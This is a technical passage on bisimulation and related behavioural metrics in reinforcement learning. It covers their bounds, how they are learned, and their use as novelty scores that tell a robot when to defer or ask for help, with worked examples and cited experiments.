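The loss can also come close to this limit. If every action in either state of the left-right example leads to the new state, the distance between the two states is still 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot that always copies "left" earns 9 in total instead of 10.9, a loss of 1.9 against a limit of 2.

Repeated copying also lowers the floor, from $V^*(t) - d$ to $V^*(t) - d(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, because the robot no longer acts optimally after the first step. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the multiplier is 19, and K's radius shrinks from 0.3 to about 0.016, so the robot would defer in E too. That is overcautious in this example, where every episode ends within two steps, but the general formula must also cover tasks that never end.

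Tao and colleagues prove the same limit of $2d/(1-\gamma)$ on the loss from transferring a policy from one decision process to another, where $d$ is the largest novelty score of any state in the new process. They note that an earlier result by Castro and Precup covered only a single step. If the original policy falls short of optimal by up to $\rho$ in its own environment, the limit grows by $\rho(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a shortfall of 0.02 raises the limit by 0.38. They calculated the limit for random problems with 20 states and five actions, running 100 trials for each discount factor from 0.1 to 0.9, and the true loss stayed below it. An earlier empirical measure of similarity between decision processes failed to bound the loss.

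The weak point for a robot is the condition that the distance stays small throughout, because the robot cannot ensure this when it sets out. It can check its novelty score at every step, but by the time the score rises, the robot may be unable to back out.

The copying bound also implies that a mentor who only advises the robot which of its own actions to take can improve on copying by at most $2d$ in one step. If a question carries a penalty $c$, asking is not worthwhile while $d$ is below $c/2$. The robot can apply this rule without stored values. The local generalization that Plaut and colleagues had to assume becomes a theorem with $L = 2$ under the bisimulation distance, but for discounted reward rather than the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

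### Why an on-policy distance does not give the same guarantee

Castro proved a matching bound for the on-policy metric, $|V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(t)| \le d_\pi(s,t)$, but it covers only the value of the policy $\pi$ whose actions the metric averages. Optimal values can differ by much more. A policy that always sidesteps earns nothing in either K or B, so the on-policy distance between them is zero, yet their optimal values are 0.9 and 0.45. The robot would rate B as highly as K because it has only compared what happens when it sidesteps in both.

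Using the optimal policy restores the bound on values, since $V^\pi$ is then $V^*$, but not the copying bound. The optimal policy moves forward in K and sidesteps in M, and both routes lead to P, so the on-policy distance is again zero. But a robot that copies "forward" from K would earn nothing in M, where sidestepping would earn 0.9. The original metric avoids this problem because it puts K and M 0.9 apart.

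### Where the guarantee runs out

A small distance guarantees a small difference in value, but states that are far apart can also have similar values, as D and M show. In Castro's example, the gap between the distance and the difference in value can be arbitrarily large. Two states both have an optimal value of $10R$, where $R$ can be a reward of any size, but they are $10R$ apart because a different action is best in each. Given the value of one state, the bound only places the other's between 0 and $20R$. An agent that defers when the distance is large is protected against a drop in value, but it also raises false alarms, whose number depends on how often unfamiliar states differ in harmless ways.

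Lax bisimulation, which can match actions that have different names, removes some of them. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008) proved that the lax distance also bounds the difference in optimal value, and more tightly than the ordinary metric does. It shrinks M's interval from 0–1.8 to exactly 0.9, but does not shrink D's. The copying bound also carries over, but only if the agent translates each action into its closest match in the new state, as Tao and colleagues show.

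Errors in the stored values widen the interval. If each stored value may be wrong by up to $e$, the safe floor is $\hat{V}(t) - d(s,t) - e$, where $\hat{V}(t)$ is the stored estimate of $V^*(t)$. If the robot simplified its planning by merging every state with a representative at most $\sigma$ away, Tao and colleagues show that its values may be wrong by up to $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$. This is half the previous limit but still ten times $\sigma$ when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

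Taking the maximum over the reference set increases the error, because it favours whichever stored value is most overestimated. With 1,000 known states of equal true value at equal distance, and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest floor will typically be about 0.32 too high. A larger reference set, normally an advantage, therefore makes the floor too high unless the robot subtracts $e$.

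The most serious limit is that a robot has to predict $d(s,t)$ from its observation when it has only just seen $s$. If it knew the rewards and transition probabilities in $s$ well enough to compute the distance, and also knew the values of the next states, it could calculate $V^*(s)$ directly and would not need the bound. If the predicted distance is too small by 0.2, the floor is too high by 0.2.

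Sampling the transitions first is possible in principle, but a guarantee of accuracy can require too many samples. For a problem with 20 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards that differ by at most 1, Tao and colleagues' formula gives about 600 million samples of each action in each state as sufficient to estimate the distances to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, but 600 million is far more than any robot could collect, and a hospital corridor is a much larger problem.

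### Methods that take the distance as given

Older nearest-neighbour methods start from the other end. They take a distance that the agent can compute and assume that it suits the task.

*Exploration in Metric State Spaces* (Kakade, Kearns and Langford, 2003) assumes that nearby experience is enough to predict what an action will do. Given $m$ recorded transitions within distance $\alpha$ of a state-action pair, some modelling procedure must predict the reward to within $\alpha$ and the next-state probabilities with total error at most $\alpha$. A pair counts as known once the agent has $m$ such transitions.

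The Metric-E³ algorithm computes two plans whenever the agent is in a known state. The first maximizes reward without leaving the known pairs, and the second is meant to reach an unknown pair. If the second plan is likely enough to succeed within $T$ steps, the agent follows it. Otherwise, the agent stops exploring and keeps to the first plan.

The agent meets at most $mN(\alpha)$ unknown pairs, where $N(\alpha)$ is the covering number, roughly the number of neighbourhoods of radius $\alpha$ needed to cover the space. The bound does not depend on the number of states, which may be infinite. When $m$ is 1, the bound holds because each unknown pair is more than $\alpha$ from every earlier one, and only a limited number of points can be that far apart.

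Closeness has a different meaning for Kakade and colleagues, and only lets an agent predict and plan. In their maze example, two places are at distance zero if one is visible from the other, and infinitely far apart otherwise. This distance breaks the triangle inequality, but their proof doesn't need it. An agent that can see a spot beside a wall can predict that moving forward from there will hit the wall. But the spot and the agent's own location may have very different values, and copying an action from one to the other could be a mistake.

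The guarantee weakens quickly as tasks get longer. Even with perfect planning, the final policy's average reward per step may fall short of the optimum by more than $3\alpha(T+1)$. For $T = 30$ steps and $\alpha = 0.01$, that is 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. A useful guarantee needs a much smaller $\alpha$, which requires many more neighbourhoods.

Later work reduced these demands. Song and Sun (2019), in *Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces*, replaced the model with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly. Cao and Krishnamurthy (2020) showed that the reward lost while learning depends on the size of the set of near-optimal actions, not on the whole space, so an agent needs detailed experience only around those actions. All of these results still assume that someone has supplied a suitable distance.

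Shrestha, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAveragers*, work from a fixed log and come closest to the pessimistic estimate above. To value an action in a new state, their method finds the $k$ nearest logged states in which the agent took that action. It averages what followed and charges a cost $C$ for each unit of distance. With a single neighbour $(s_i, a)$, which earned reward $r_i$ and led to $s_i'$, the estimate is

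$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde{Q}(s_i', a') - C\,\|s - s_i\|$$

The distance is Euclidean, between whatever vectors represent the states. The correct penalty per unit of distance, $C$, is known to be 1 for the true bisimulation metric but is unknown for a Euclidean distance. Shrestha and colleagues suggest setting $C$ to the same order of magnitude as the logged rewards.

They tested the penalty on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, using the true four-number state as the representation and logs of 100,000 transitions. With $C = 0$ the policy was extremely poor on every log, even though the task is simple and the logs were large, because the planner exploited places where the nearest data was too far away to be reliable. With a very large $C$ the policy stayed as close as it could to logged behaviour, which worked when a well-trained agent had produced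 the log but failed when the log contained many random actions. Between those extremes, the value of $C$ made little difference.

Shrestha and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss. Apart from a term for random outcomes, it is $2L\bar{d}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar{d}$ is the largest average distance from any state-action pair to its $k$ neighbours. This is the copying bound, with $L$ converting Euclidean distance into value. $L$ must be at least as large as the steepest change in value anywhere in the space. If the risk from a spot on an X-ray jumps at 3 mm, as in Plaut and colleagues' example, no finite $L$ is large enough and the bound guarantees nothing. Dadashi and colleagues' method, PLOFF, also penalises distance but learns the distance from the log.

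## What happens to the distance when the agent's policy changes?

The on-policy bisimulation metric of Castro fixes a policy $\pi$ and compares only what happens under it, so an action that the policy never takes does not count. Write $r^\pi(s)$ for the average reward that the policy earns in $s$, and $P^\pi(s)$ for the distribution of next states when the policy chooses the action. The metric is the distance that satisfies

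$$d_\pi(s,t) = |r^\pi(s) - r^\pi(t)| + \gamma\, W_1(d_\pi)\big(P^\pi(s), P^\pi(t)\big)$$

The distance now weights each action by how often the policy takes it. It no longer takes the maximum over actions, so the worst-case pessimism is gone. The table gives distances from K, with $\gamma = 0.9$ as before, for policies that sidestep with the same probability in both states.

| New state | Never sidesteps | Sidesteps 10% of the time | Sidesteps 50% of the time | Always sidesteps | Original metric |
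|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (new poster), C (broken vase) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (forward leads to half the reward) | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.45 |
| D (sidestepping costs 1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| E (forward sometimes leads to half the reward) | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.09 |
| M (the two actions have swapped effects) | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the robot chooses its actions by coin toss, the distance between M and K is 0, because the metric no longer compares the two states action by action and a coin toss leads to the same places from both.

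The on-policy distance bounds differences in $V^\pi$ but not in $V^*$. This limitation matters less for deferral, because a robot that goes ahead will follow its own policy. The value to compare with the value of deferring is therefore $V^\pi(s)$, which is at least $V^\pi(t) - d_\pi(s,t)$. The robot also doesn't copy a neighbour's action, so it avoids the extra loss from doing so.

If a policy behaves differently in two states that differ only in appearance, the on-policy distance can exceed the original one. If the robot moves forward in K but sidesteps whenever it sees the poster, A is 0.9 from K. The larger distance is useful here because the robot really does lose 0.9 there. But suppose a corridor offers a reward of either 0.9 now or 1 a step later. Both options are worth 0.9 after discounting, so a robot that takes the first when there is a poster and the second when there is none acts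 optimally in both cases. Yet the distance between the corridor with the poster and the one without is $0.9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.8$. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, point out that even an optimal policy does not guarantee that the on-policy metric ignores irrelevant differences. The metric is guaranteed to ignore them if the policy does.

### Scores that go stale

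Suppose the robot always moves forward and asks for help when the distance to K exceeds 0.1. D is at distance 0, so the robot goes ahead there without asking. Then a training update leaves it sidestepping 20% of the time. D is now 0.2 from K and should trigger a request, although the building is the same and the robot has collected no new data. If the robot still used the distance computed before the update, it would go ahead at D despite the hazard.

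Stored values also become outdated when the policy changes. Under the forward-only policy, K has a value of 0.9, which gives a lower bound of 0.9 on D's value. If the robot starts to sidestep 10% of the time, K's value drops to 0.81 and the lower bound for D drops to $0.81 - 0.1 = 0.71$, which is also D's true value. If deferring is worth 0.8, a robot using the old numbers wrongly goes ahead in D. Updating only the distance gives a bound of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, and the robot makes the same mistake.

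In tasks that never end, a small change of policy, such as a little random exploration, can increase the distance between two places enough to make a familiar one count as novel. Suppose two places each give a robot a reward of 1 per step and keep it where it is, except that sidestepping in the second drops it into a pit where the reward is 0 forever. The distance between them is 0 if the robot never sidesteps, 0.83 if it sidesteps 1% of the time and 4.7 if it sidesteps 10% of the time.

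Kemertas and Jepson (2022), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics*, bound how far the metric can move. Let $\alpha$ be the total variation distance between the old and new policies in the state where they differ most, which is the largest probability by which the two disagree about any set of actions. For rewards between 0 and 1, no distance between two states changes by more than

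$$\frac{2\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The formula comes from adding the largest effects a policy change can have. Shifting probability $\alpha$ between actions changes a state's average reward by at most $\alpha$ and moves at most $\alpha$ of its next-state probability. That probability moves a distance of at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the greatest possible distance between two states. Both states being compared can change in this way, so one round of the calculation changes the distance between them by at most $2\alpha/(1-\gamma)$. Repeating the rounds can multiply this change by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

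At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is $200\alpha$. In the pit example, a 1% change of policy moves the distance by 0.83, and the bound is 2, so it is not very loose. But no distance can exceed 10 there, so the bound gives no information once the policies differ by 5% in any state. The bound guarantees that no score has moved by more than 0.1 only if the agent changes its policy by at most one action in 2,000.

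Checking individual states can give a much tighter bound. Fixing a policy turns a decision process into a Markov chain, which moves from state to state without further choices. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics*, a 2026 paper on fitting such chains to data, notes that the distance between two chains therefore compares the behaviour of two policies. This makes it possible to compare a state with itself before and after a policy update. When the robot starts to sidestep 10% of the time, the distance between the old and new versions of K is 0.09, and for D it is 0.19. By the triangle inequality, the distance between K and D can have changed by at most the sum, 0.28; the actual change is 0.1. This check requires the rewards and transitions under both policies, including what sidestepping does in D.

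### The MICo distance

The on-policy metric still needs a Wasserstein distance for every pair of states. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, dropped that step. Their distance, whose name stands for "matching under independent couplings", draws the two next states independently and averages the distance between them:

$$U_\pi(s,t) = |r^\pi(s) - r^\pi(t)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P^\pi(s),\; t' \sim P^\pi(t)}\big[U_\pi(s',t')\big]$$

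By the paper's estimate, taking a plain average instead of searching for an optimal transport plan reduces the computation by a factor of about $|S|$, the number of states, and considering one policy instead of every action reduces it by another factor of $|A|$, the number of actions.

More importantly for a robot, it can learn this distance from experience. It takes two recorded transitions, one from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ and one from $t$ to $t'$ with reward $\tilde r$, and moves its estimate of $U_\pi(s,t)$ part of the way towards $|r - \tilde r| + \gamma U_\pi(s',t')$. Because the two transitions are independent draws, the next-state term is right on average. Castro and colleagues prove convergence if rewards depend only on the state, and note that otherwise the agent should switch to a distance between state-action pairs. State D shows why this condition matters. With a 10% chance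 of sidestepping, exactly one of two visits to D incurs the penalty 18% of the time, so the sampled rewards differ by 0.18 on average even though the expected reward is the same on both visits.

Independent draws also give a state a nonzero distance from itself, as in the revised metric of Zhang and colleagues. From K, a robot that sidesteps 10% of the time reaches P on 90% of visits and ends the episode on the other 10%. Two independent visits have different outcomes with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, and P is at distance 1 from the end of the episode. K's distance from itself is therefore $0.9 \times 0.18 = 0.162$, enough to trigger a request at a threshold of 0.1.

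Castro and colleagues call such a distance a diffuse metric. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but the distance from a state to itself can be greater than zero. They state that this self-distance is zero only if everything that follows is deterministic. That is slightly too strong, because it is also zero when random moves lead only between states with identical rewards.

Raising the threshold by 0.162 would not solve the problem, since each state has its own self-distance. K's self-distance would be 0.45 if the chance of sidestepping were 50%. Under the 10% policy, a state N where both actions lead to P is 0.09 from K. This makes N closer to K than K is to itself, because K's outcome is random but N's is not.

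### The reduced distance and what it guarantees

The obvious repair is to subtract the self-distances. The reduced MICo distance is

$$\Pi U_\pi(s,t) = U_\pi(s,t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(U_\pi(s,s) + U_\pi(t,t)\big)$$

It puts every state at distance zero from itself but loses the bound on values. The next table compares the distances from K under the policy that sidesteps 10% of the time.

| State | Difference in $V^\pi$ from K | On-policy metric | MICo | Reduced MICo |
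|---|---|---|---|---|
| K itself, A | 0 | 0 | 0.162 | 0 |
| B | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.486 | 0.365 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.262 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.227 | 0.015 |
| M | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.738 | 0.576 |
| N | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

The reduced distance is too small for B, E, M and N, and for N it is a tenth of the difference in value. Castro and colleagues also give a counterexample, with a reduced distance of 1.29 between states whose values differ by 1.8. On randomly generated problems, they found that the reduced distance was above the difference in value on average, but it can still be too small for the particular state an agent has to decide about.

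Two years later the same group worked out what the reduced distance is. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, begin with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two states are instead of how different. For rewards between −1 and 1, theirs is

$$k_\pi(s,t) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}|r^\pi(s) - r^\pi(t)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[k_\pi(s',t')\big]$$

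with the next states again drawn independently. Any valid kernel places each state at a point in a space where ordinary geometry applies. The squared distance between two of these points is exactly the reduced MICo distance.

The numbers in the table are small because of the squaring. When two states earn the same reward and differ only in their chance of reaching P rather than the end of the episode, the reduced distance is $\gamma$ times the square of the difference in probability. Suppose a state is like N except that it ends the episode 1% of the time without reaching P. Its value is 0.009 lower than N's, and its on-policy distance from N is also 0.009, but its reduced distance is only 0.00009. Because the reduced distance is almost zero for rare dangers, it is a poor choice for deferral in its raw form.

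Squared distances can also break the triangle inequality. If three states reach P with probability 0, 0.5 and 1, each outer state is 0.225 from the middle one, but the outer two are 0.9 apart. Taking the square root restores the inequality and turns 0.00009 back into about 0.0095. The square root also magnifies small differences in reward (D goes from 0.1 to 0.32), so the threshold has to change too.

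The kernel paper recovers a weaker bound on values:

$$|V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(t)| \le \Pi U_\pi(s,t) + \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance, over all states, of the average reward in the next state. The extra term is zero when the next reward is certain, but in the example K makes $\sigma$ at least 0.3, so the term is at least 4.2, even though no two values differ by more than 1 under this policy. A sharper version adds up how far rewards can diverge along the paths from the two states. For K and N it gives 0.099, close to the true difference of 0.09, but it requires detailed knowledge of what follows each state, which a robot lacks in a new place.

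The kernel view shows that the reduced distance can be represented exactly as a squared distance between vectors in Euclidean space, which is impossible for many distances, however many dimensions the space has. Castro and colleagues also prove that $8\ln(n)/\epsilon^2$ dimensions are enough to keep the relative error of every squared distance to at most $\epsilon$, where $n$ is the number of states the distance can tell apart. With a million such states, 442 dimensions are enough for an error of 50% and about 11,000 for an error of 10%. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such vectors.

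### Training an encoder to match the distance

An agent with a camera has no table of states, so it trains an encoder $\phi$ whose vectors lie as far apart as the metric requires. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) uses the standard objective, the squared gap between the distance of two vectors and the on-policy distance of their states. Since the agent doesn't know the true on-policy distance, it builds a target from its own current estimates:

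$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(d_\phi(s,t) - |r_s - r_t| - \gamma\, D_\phi(s',t')\big)^2\Big]$$

The agent draws two transitions from its replay buffer, the store of its past experience. It encodes their starting states as vectors and measures the distance $d_\phi$ between them. The target is the difference in reward plus the discounted distance $D_\phi$ between the next states, and the agent adjusts the encoder to bring $d_\phi$ closer to this target. Many methods hold the target fixed during each adjustment so that $d_\phi$ moves towards the target rather than the reverse.

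Most of the methods in this family change one or two terms of that formula. DBC (Deep Bisimulation for Control), which Amy Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the next-state term. It trains a model to predict the next vector as a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a spread for each coordinate. The Wasserstein distance between two such Gaussians has a simple formula if it averages squared distances instead of plain ones:

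$$W_2 = \sqrt{\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \|\sigma_1 - \sigma_2\|^2}$$

MICo needs no such model and compares the two recorded next states directly. Its distance between vectors is half the sum of their squared lengths plus $\beta$ times the angle between them. The lengths can account for the self-distances, so that the angular term represents the reduced distance. Castro and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which limits the angular term to about 0.31. A novelty score based on that term would therefore give very different hazards similar scores once they were far enough away.

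*SimSR* (2021) scales every vector to length 1 and changes the distance between vectors to the cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and at most 2. According to Luo and colleagues, it also draws the next vectors from a learned model instead of encoding the recorded next observations.

RAP, by Chen and Pan (2022), corrects the reward term. The definition compares average rewards, but the agent sees only single rewards, whose differences include chance. RAP therefore trains a model to predict the variance of each state's reward and uses the identity

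$$|r^\pi(s) - r^\pi(t)| = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(r_s - r_t)^2\big] - \mathrm{Var}(r_s) - \mathrm{Var}(r_t)}$$

For two visits to D under the 10% policy, the average squared difference is 0.18 and each variance is 0.09, so the corrected difference is zero, as it should be.

| Method | Reward term | Next-state term | Distance between vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | Difference between sampled rewards | Wasserstein distance between predicted Gaussians | Sum of coordinate differences |
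| MICo | Difference between sampled rewards | Distance between recorded next states | Lengths plus angle |
| SimSR | Difference between sampled rewards | Distance between next vectors drawn from a model | Cosine distance |
| RAP | Sampled difference corrected for variance | As in DBC | Based on angle |

The published code departs from these definitions in places. DBC's, for example, softens small differences in both rewards and vectors.

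In 2021, Castro and colleagues added the MICo loss to five agents that learn to play Atari video games and ran each on 60 games, five times per game. The average of the middle half of the results rose for all five agents. This was an early sign that an agent could learn such a distance at scale, though Luo and colleagues later found that the metric loss adds little on its own. Neither study tested whether the distance identifies unfamiliar states.

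Luo and colleagues identify a more serious problem for a novelty score. All these distances are defined for the current policy, but the agent collected the rewards in the replay buffer under whatever policy it had at the time. Suppose nine tenths of the visits to K and D date from when the robot always moved forward, and the rest from now, when it always sidesteps. Training on this mixture is like training on a single policy that sidesteps 10% of the time, so the loss pushes the distance between K and D towards 0.1, although the distance under the current policy is 1. A score trained this way can be stale even if the agent updates its encoder at every step.

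### Learning the metric and the policy together

During training, the policy depends on the encoder, the encoder is trained to match a distance that depends on the policy, and both keep changing. The original convergence proof for DBC assumed a policy that continuously improves. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong object that this assumption is too strong, because a bad distance can stop the policy from improving. For instance, if the current policy earns the same reward in every state, the on-policy metric puts all states at distance zero, even if other actions would earn different rewards.

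They also show that the learned next-state model can make distances grow without limit. A true on-policy distance cannot exceed the range of rewards divided by $1-\gamma$, or 10 for rewards between 0 and 1 at $\gamma = 0.9$. A model that predicts vectors outside that range makes the next targets larger. They prove that a unique, bounded metric exists for an approximate model if its predictions stay within the space of valid states, and they enforce this limit by capping the vectors' length. On a pole-balancing task with rare rewards, DBC's vectors exploded and its performance diverged, while the version with the cap reached the maximum score.

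A bounded distance can still be wrong. By their analysis, if the estimated average reward is off by up to 0.01 in each state, distances can be off by up to 0.2 at $\gamma = 0.9$. An equal error in the predicted next states, measured as a Wasserstein distance, can add 0.18. Any guarantee for a deferral threshold of 0.1 would require far more accurate models.

Kemertas and Jepson do not assume that the policy steadily improves. Their procedure computes an approximate metric for the current policy, merges states that are close, estimates the values of the merged states, improves the policy and repeats. If every merged group has radius at most $\epsilon$, all other steps are exact and the sequence of policies converges, the final policy falls short of optimal by at most $4\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. If the policies keep oscillating, the denominator becomes $(1-\gamma)^3$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$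 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the two bounds are 3.6 and 36. The second is uninformative because no policy can fall short by more than 10.

Smaller policy updates help the metric estimate keep up with the policy. In a second version of the procedure, each new policy mixes a small share $\alpha$ of the improved policy into the old one, and the metric calculation starts from the previous metric instead of from zero. A small step moves the true metric only slightly, so the old estimate remains a good starting point. Kemertas and Jepson tested this on two problems with 200 states that form 20 groups of equivalent states. The grouping kept oscillating and never matched the true one when they used full policy updates. The algorithm recovered a near-perfect grouping with every smaller step they tried, but the policy improved more slowly. Both problems were small and had known transitions, and mixing two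 policies exactly is much harder when both are neural networks.

### Which policy should a deferral score use?

The current policy is the natural choice for computing the distance, because deciding to go ahead means letting that policy act. The policy has to include everything the robot might do, such as random exploration and emergency manoeuvres. For example, if a robot seldom sidesteps but will do so when somebody blocks the corridor, its distance needs to account for sidestepping. The scores don't become outdated if the policy is frozen before the robot goes into service. A robot that keeps learning should store the original observations rather than their vectors, and recompute distances and values after each update.

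Distances under the policy that collected the data are easier to measure and stay fixed, but they are the wrong ones to use wherever the robot now acts differently. Castro and colleagues note that standard corrections for off-policy data can be applied to MICo. These corrections give more weight to recorded actions that the current policy takes more often than the old one did. If the old policy sidestepped 1% of the time and the new one does so 10% of the time, each recorded sidestep counts ten times as much. But if the data came from a mentor who always moved forward, they contain no sidesteps to reweight. The distance from K to D is then unknown for a robot that sidesteps, and a cautious robot should treat D as unfamiliar.

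Using several policies is safer. The agent can compute a distance for each policy and take the largest. The result is still a pseudometric, and it bounds the difference in value for every policy in the set. In the running example, "always forward" and "always sidestep" are enough to reproduce the original metric. Longer tasks need more policies, because the worst action can change from step to step. A learning robot might include its present policy, the next update it is considering and its emergency behaviour. Adding every possible policy would bring back false alarms, since some policies react to posters.

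The revised metric of Zhang and colleagues can also check a single departure from the policy. It includes a distance between state-action pairs, which bounds how much the value of taking one action and then following $\pi$ can differ between two states. For a robot that always moves forward, this distance between K and D is 0 for moving forward and 1 for sidestepping. The robot could move forward in D as usual but ask before sidestepping, provided it has some evidence of what sidestepping does there.

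## Can familiarity be judged by the actions a state calls for?

The on-policy bisimulation metric can put K and M at distance zero even though they call for different actions. In *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) compared the actions instead. Under their policy similarity metric, two states are close if the best actions are similar, both in those states and in the steps that follow.

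### The definition

The metric is the distance that satisfies

$$d^*(s,t) = \text{DIST}\big(\pi^*(s), \pi^*(t)\big) + \gamma\, W_1(d^*)\big(P^{\pi^*}(s), P^{\pi^*}(t)\big)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. This is the on-policy bisimulation equation with the reward difference replaced by DIST, a distance between two distributions over actions. For a short list of actions, Agarwal and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is 1 if the policy never takes the same action in both states. For continuous actions, such as motor commands, they use the difference between the average actions.

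The second term matters when the first actions agree but later ones don't. Suppose the robot should move forward in both K and another state W, but then has to sidestep after W and continue forward after K. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance between W and K is then 0.9.

The table applies the metric to the running example. All actions are equally good in P and Q, so we assume the robot keeps moving forward there.

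| State | Best action | Policy similarity distance from K | Optimal value | Loss from taking the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, A (new poster), C (broken vase) | Forward | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B (forward leads to half the reward) | Forward | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| D (sidestepping costs 1) | Forward | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| E (forward sometimes leads to half the reward) | Forward | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
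| M (the two actions have swapped effects) | Sidestep | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The metric correctly separates M from K and shows that the robot can reuse "forward" everywhere else. But it does not reflect the stakes, such as B being worth half as much as K or the extra penalty of 1 for a mistake in D.

It can also exaggerate trivial differences. If left earns 1 and right earns 0.999 in one state, and the rewards are reversed in another, the two states are at least 1 apart, although choosing the wrong action reduces the reward by only 0.001. Ties between actions cause the same problem. If the robot moved forward in P but sidestepped in Q, B would be 0.9 from K, even though the two actions are equally good.

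### What ignoring rewards buys

Agarwal and colleagues deliberately left rewards out, because a change in the size of rewards can make a bisimulation metric match the wrong states. Suppose an errand has two steps that call for different actions, and each correct step earns a reward of 3 in a familiar building but 1 in a new one. Under the bisimulation metric, the first step in the new building is 3.8 from the first step in the familiar building but only 3 from the second. A robot that copied the action from the nearest familiar step would therefore take the wrong one. The policy similarity distance between the two first steps is 0.

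They also prove a bound for an agent that always copies the best action from the nearest known state. If the distance to that state is $d$ at the start, the expected discounted number of wrong actions is at most

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, d$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is $19d$. The total cannot exceed 10, so the bound is informative only when $d$ is below about 0.53. Unlike the earlier limit on the loss from repeated copying, this bound requires only the distance at the start, because that distance already accounts for what happens afterwards.

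Multiplying the limit on wrong actions by the most reward that one wrong action can lose in any state gives a limit on lost reward. The metric doesn't provide that maximum loss per action. For $d = 0.01$ the limit is 0.19 wrong actions, so the total loss is at most 0.17 if the worst mistake loses 0.9 and at most 0.36 if it loses 1.9.

Agarwal and colleagues state that bisimulation cannot give a bound like theirs, which is true of the on-policy metric, as K and M show. But Tao, Xu and You show in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) that a metric that compares every action does bound the reward lost. Policy similarity instead bounds the number of wrong actions.

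### Training an encoder, and the jumping task

Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea on a simple video game in which the agent moves from left to right and has to jump at one exact distance from an obstacle. The obstacle has 26 possible positions and the floor 11 possible heights, which makes 286 tasks. They trained the agent on 18 of these tasks and tested it on the other 268 without further learning. Each training task contains a single jump, so the agent saw only 18 examples of the action that matters most.

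Two states in different tasks have distance 0 if the agent is equally far from having to jump. If it has to jump in 10 steps in one task and 11 in the other, the best actions differ at those two steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the distance is then $0.99^{10} + 0.99^{11} \approx 1.8$.

The encoder learns by contrast. For each state $y$ on the optimal path through one training task, the method finds the closest state $\tilde{x}$ on the optimal path through another. It converts distances to similarities with $\Gamma = \exp(-d^*/\beta)$ and minimises

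$$-\log \frac{\Gamma(\tilde{x},y)\, e^{\lambda s(\tilde{x},y)}}{\Gamma(\tilde{x},y)\, e^{\lambda s(\tilde{x},y)} + \sum_{x' \neq \tilde{x}} \big(1-\Gamma(x',y)\big)\, e^{\lambda s(x',y)}}$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between two encoded vectors, and $\lambda$ sets how sensitive the loss is to it. Training pulls the vector for $y$ towards the vector for $\tilde{x}$ and pushes it away from the vectors for other states. The factor $1-\Gamma$ removes this push for any other state that also calls for the same actions.

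For the jumping task, $\beta$ was 0.01, so two states 0.05 apart have a similarity below 0.01. The encoder therefore learns whether two states match but very little about how far apart they are. A deferral threshold chosen for the metric would not be valid for the encoder's vectors.

The next table shows the percentage of unseen tasks solved, averaged over 100 runs. The training tasks were spread out ("wide"), bunched together ("narrow") or random. RandConv augments the training data by randomly altering the colours and textures of the images.

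| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Copying by exact bisimulation distance | 17.9 | 17.9 | 30.9 |
| Policy similarity embedding | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| RandConv alone | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| RandConv with on-policy bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| RandConv with policy similarity embedding | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

The bisimulation copier lost on two of the three layouts even though it had the unfair advantage of knowing the true rewards and dynamics of the test tasks. Rewards are a poor guide in this game because the agent earns 1 per step and 100 at the end. The on-policy metric therefore matched states that were equally far from the start, even though those states may call for different actions.

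The training loss mattered as much as the metric. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the encoder to match policy similarity distances by minimising squared differences, the standard objective for on-policy metrics, success on the wide layout fell from 87.0% to 17.5%, well below RandConv alone.

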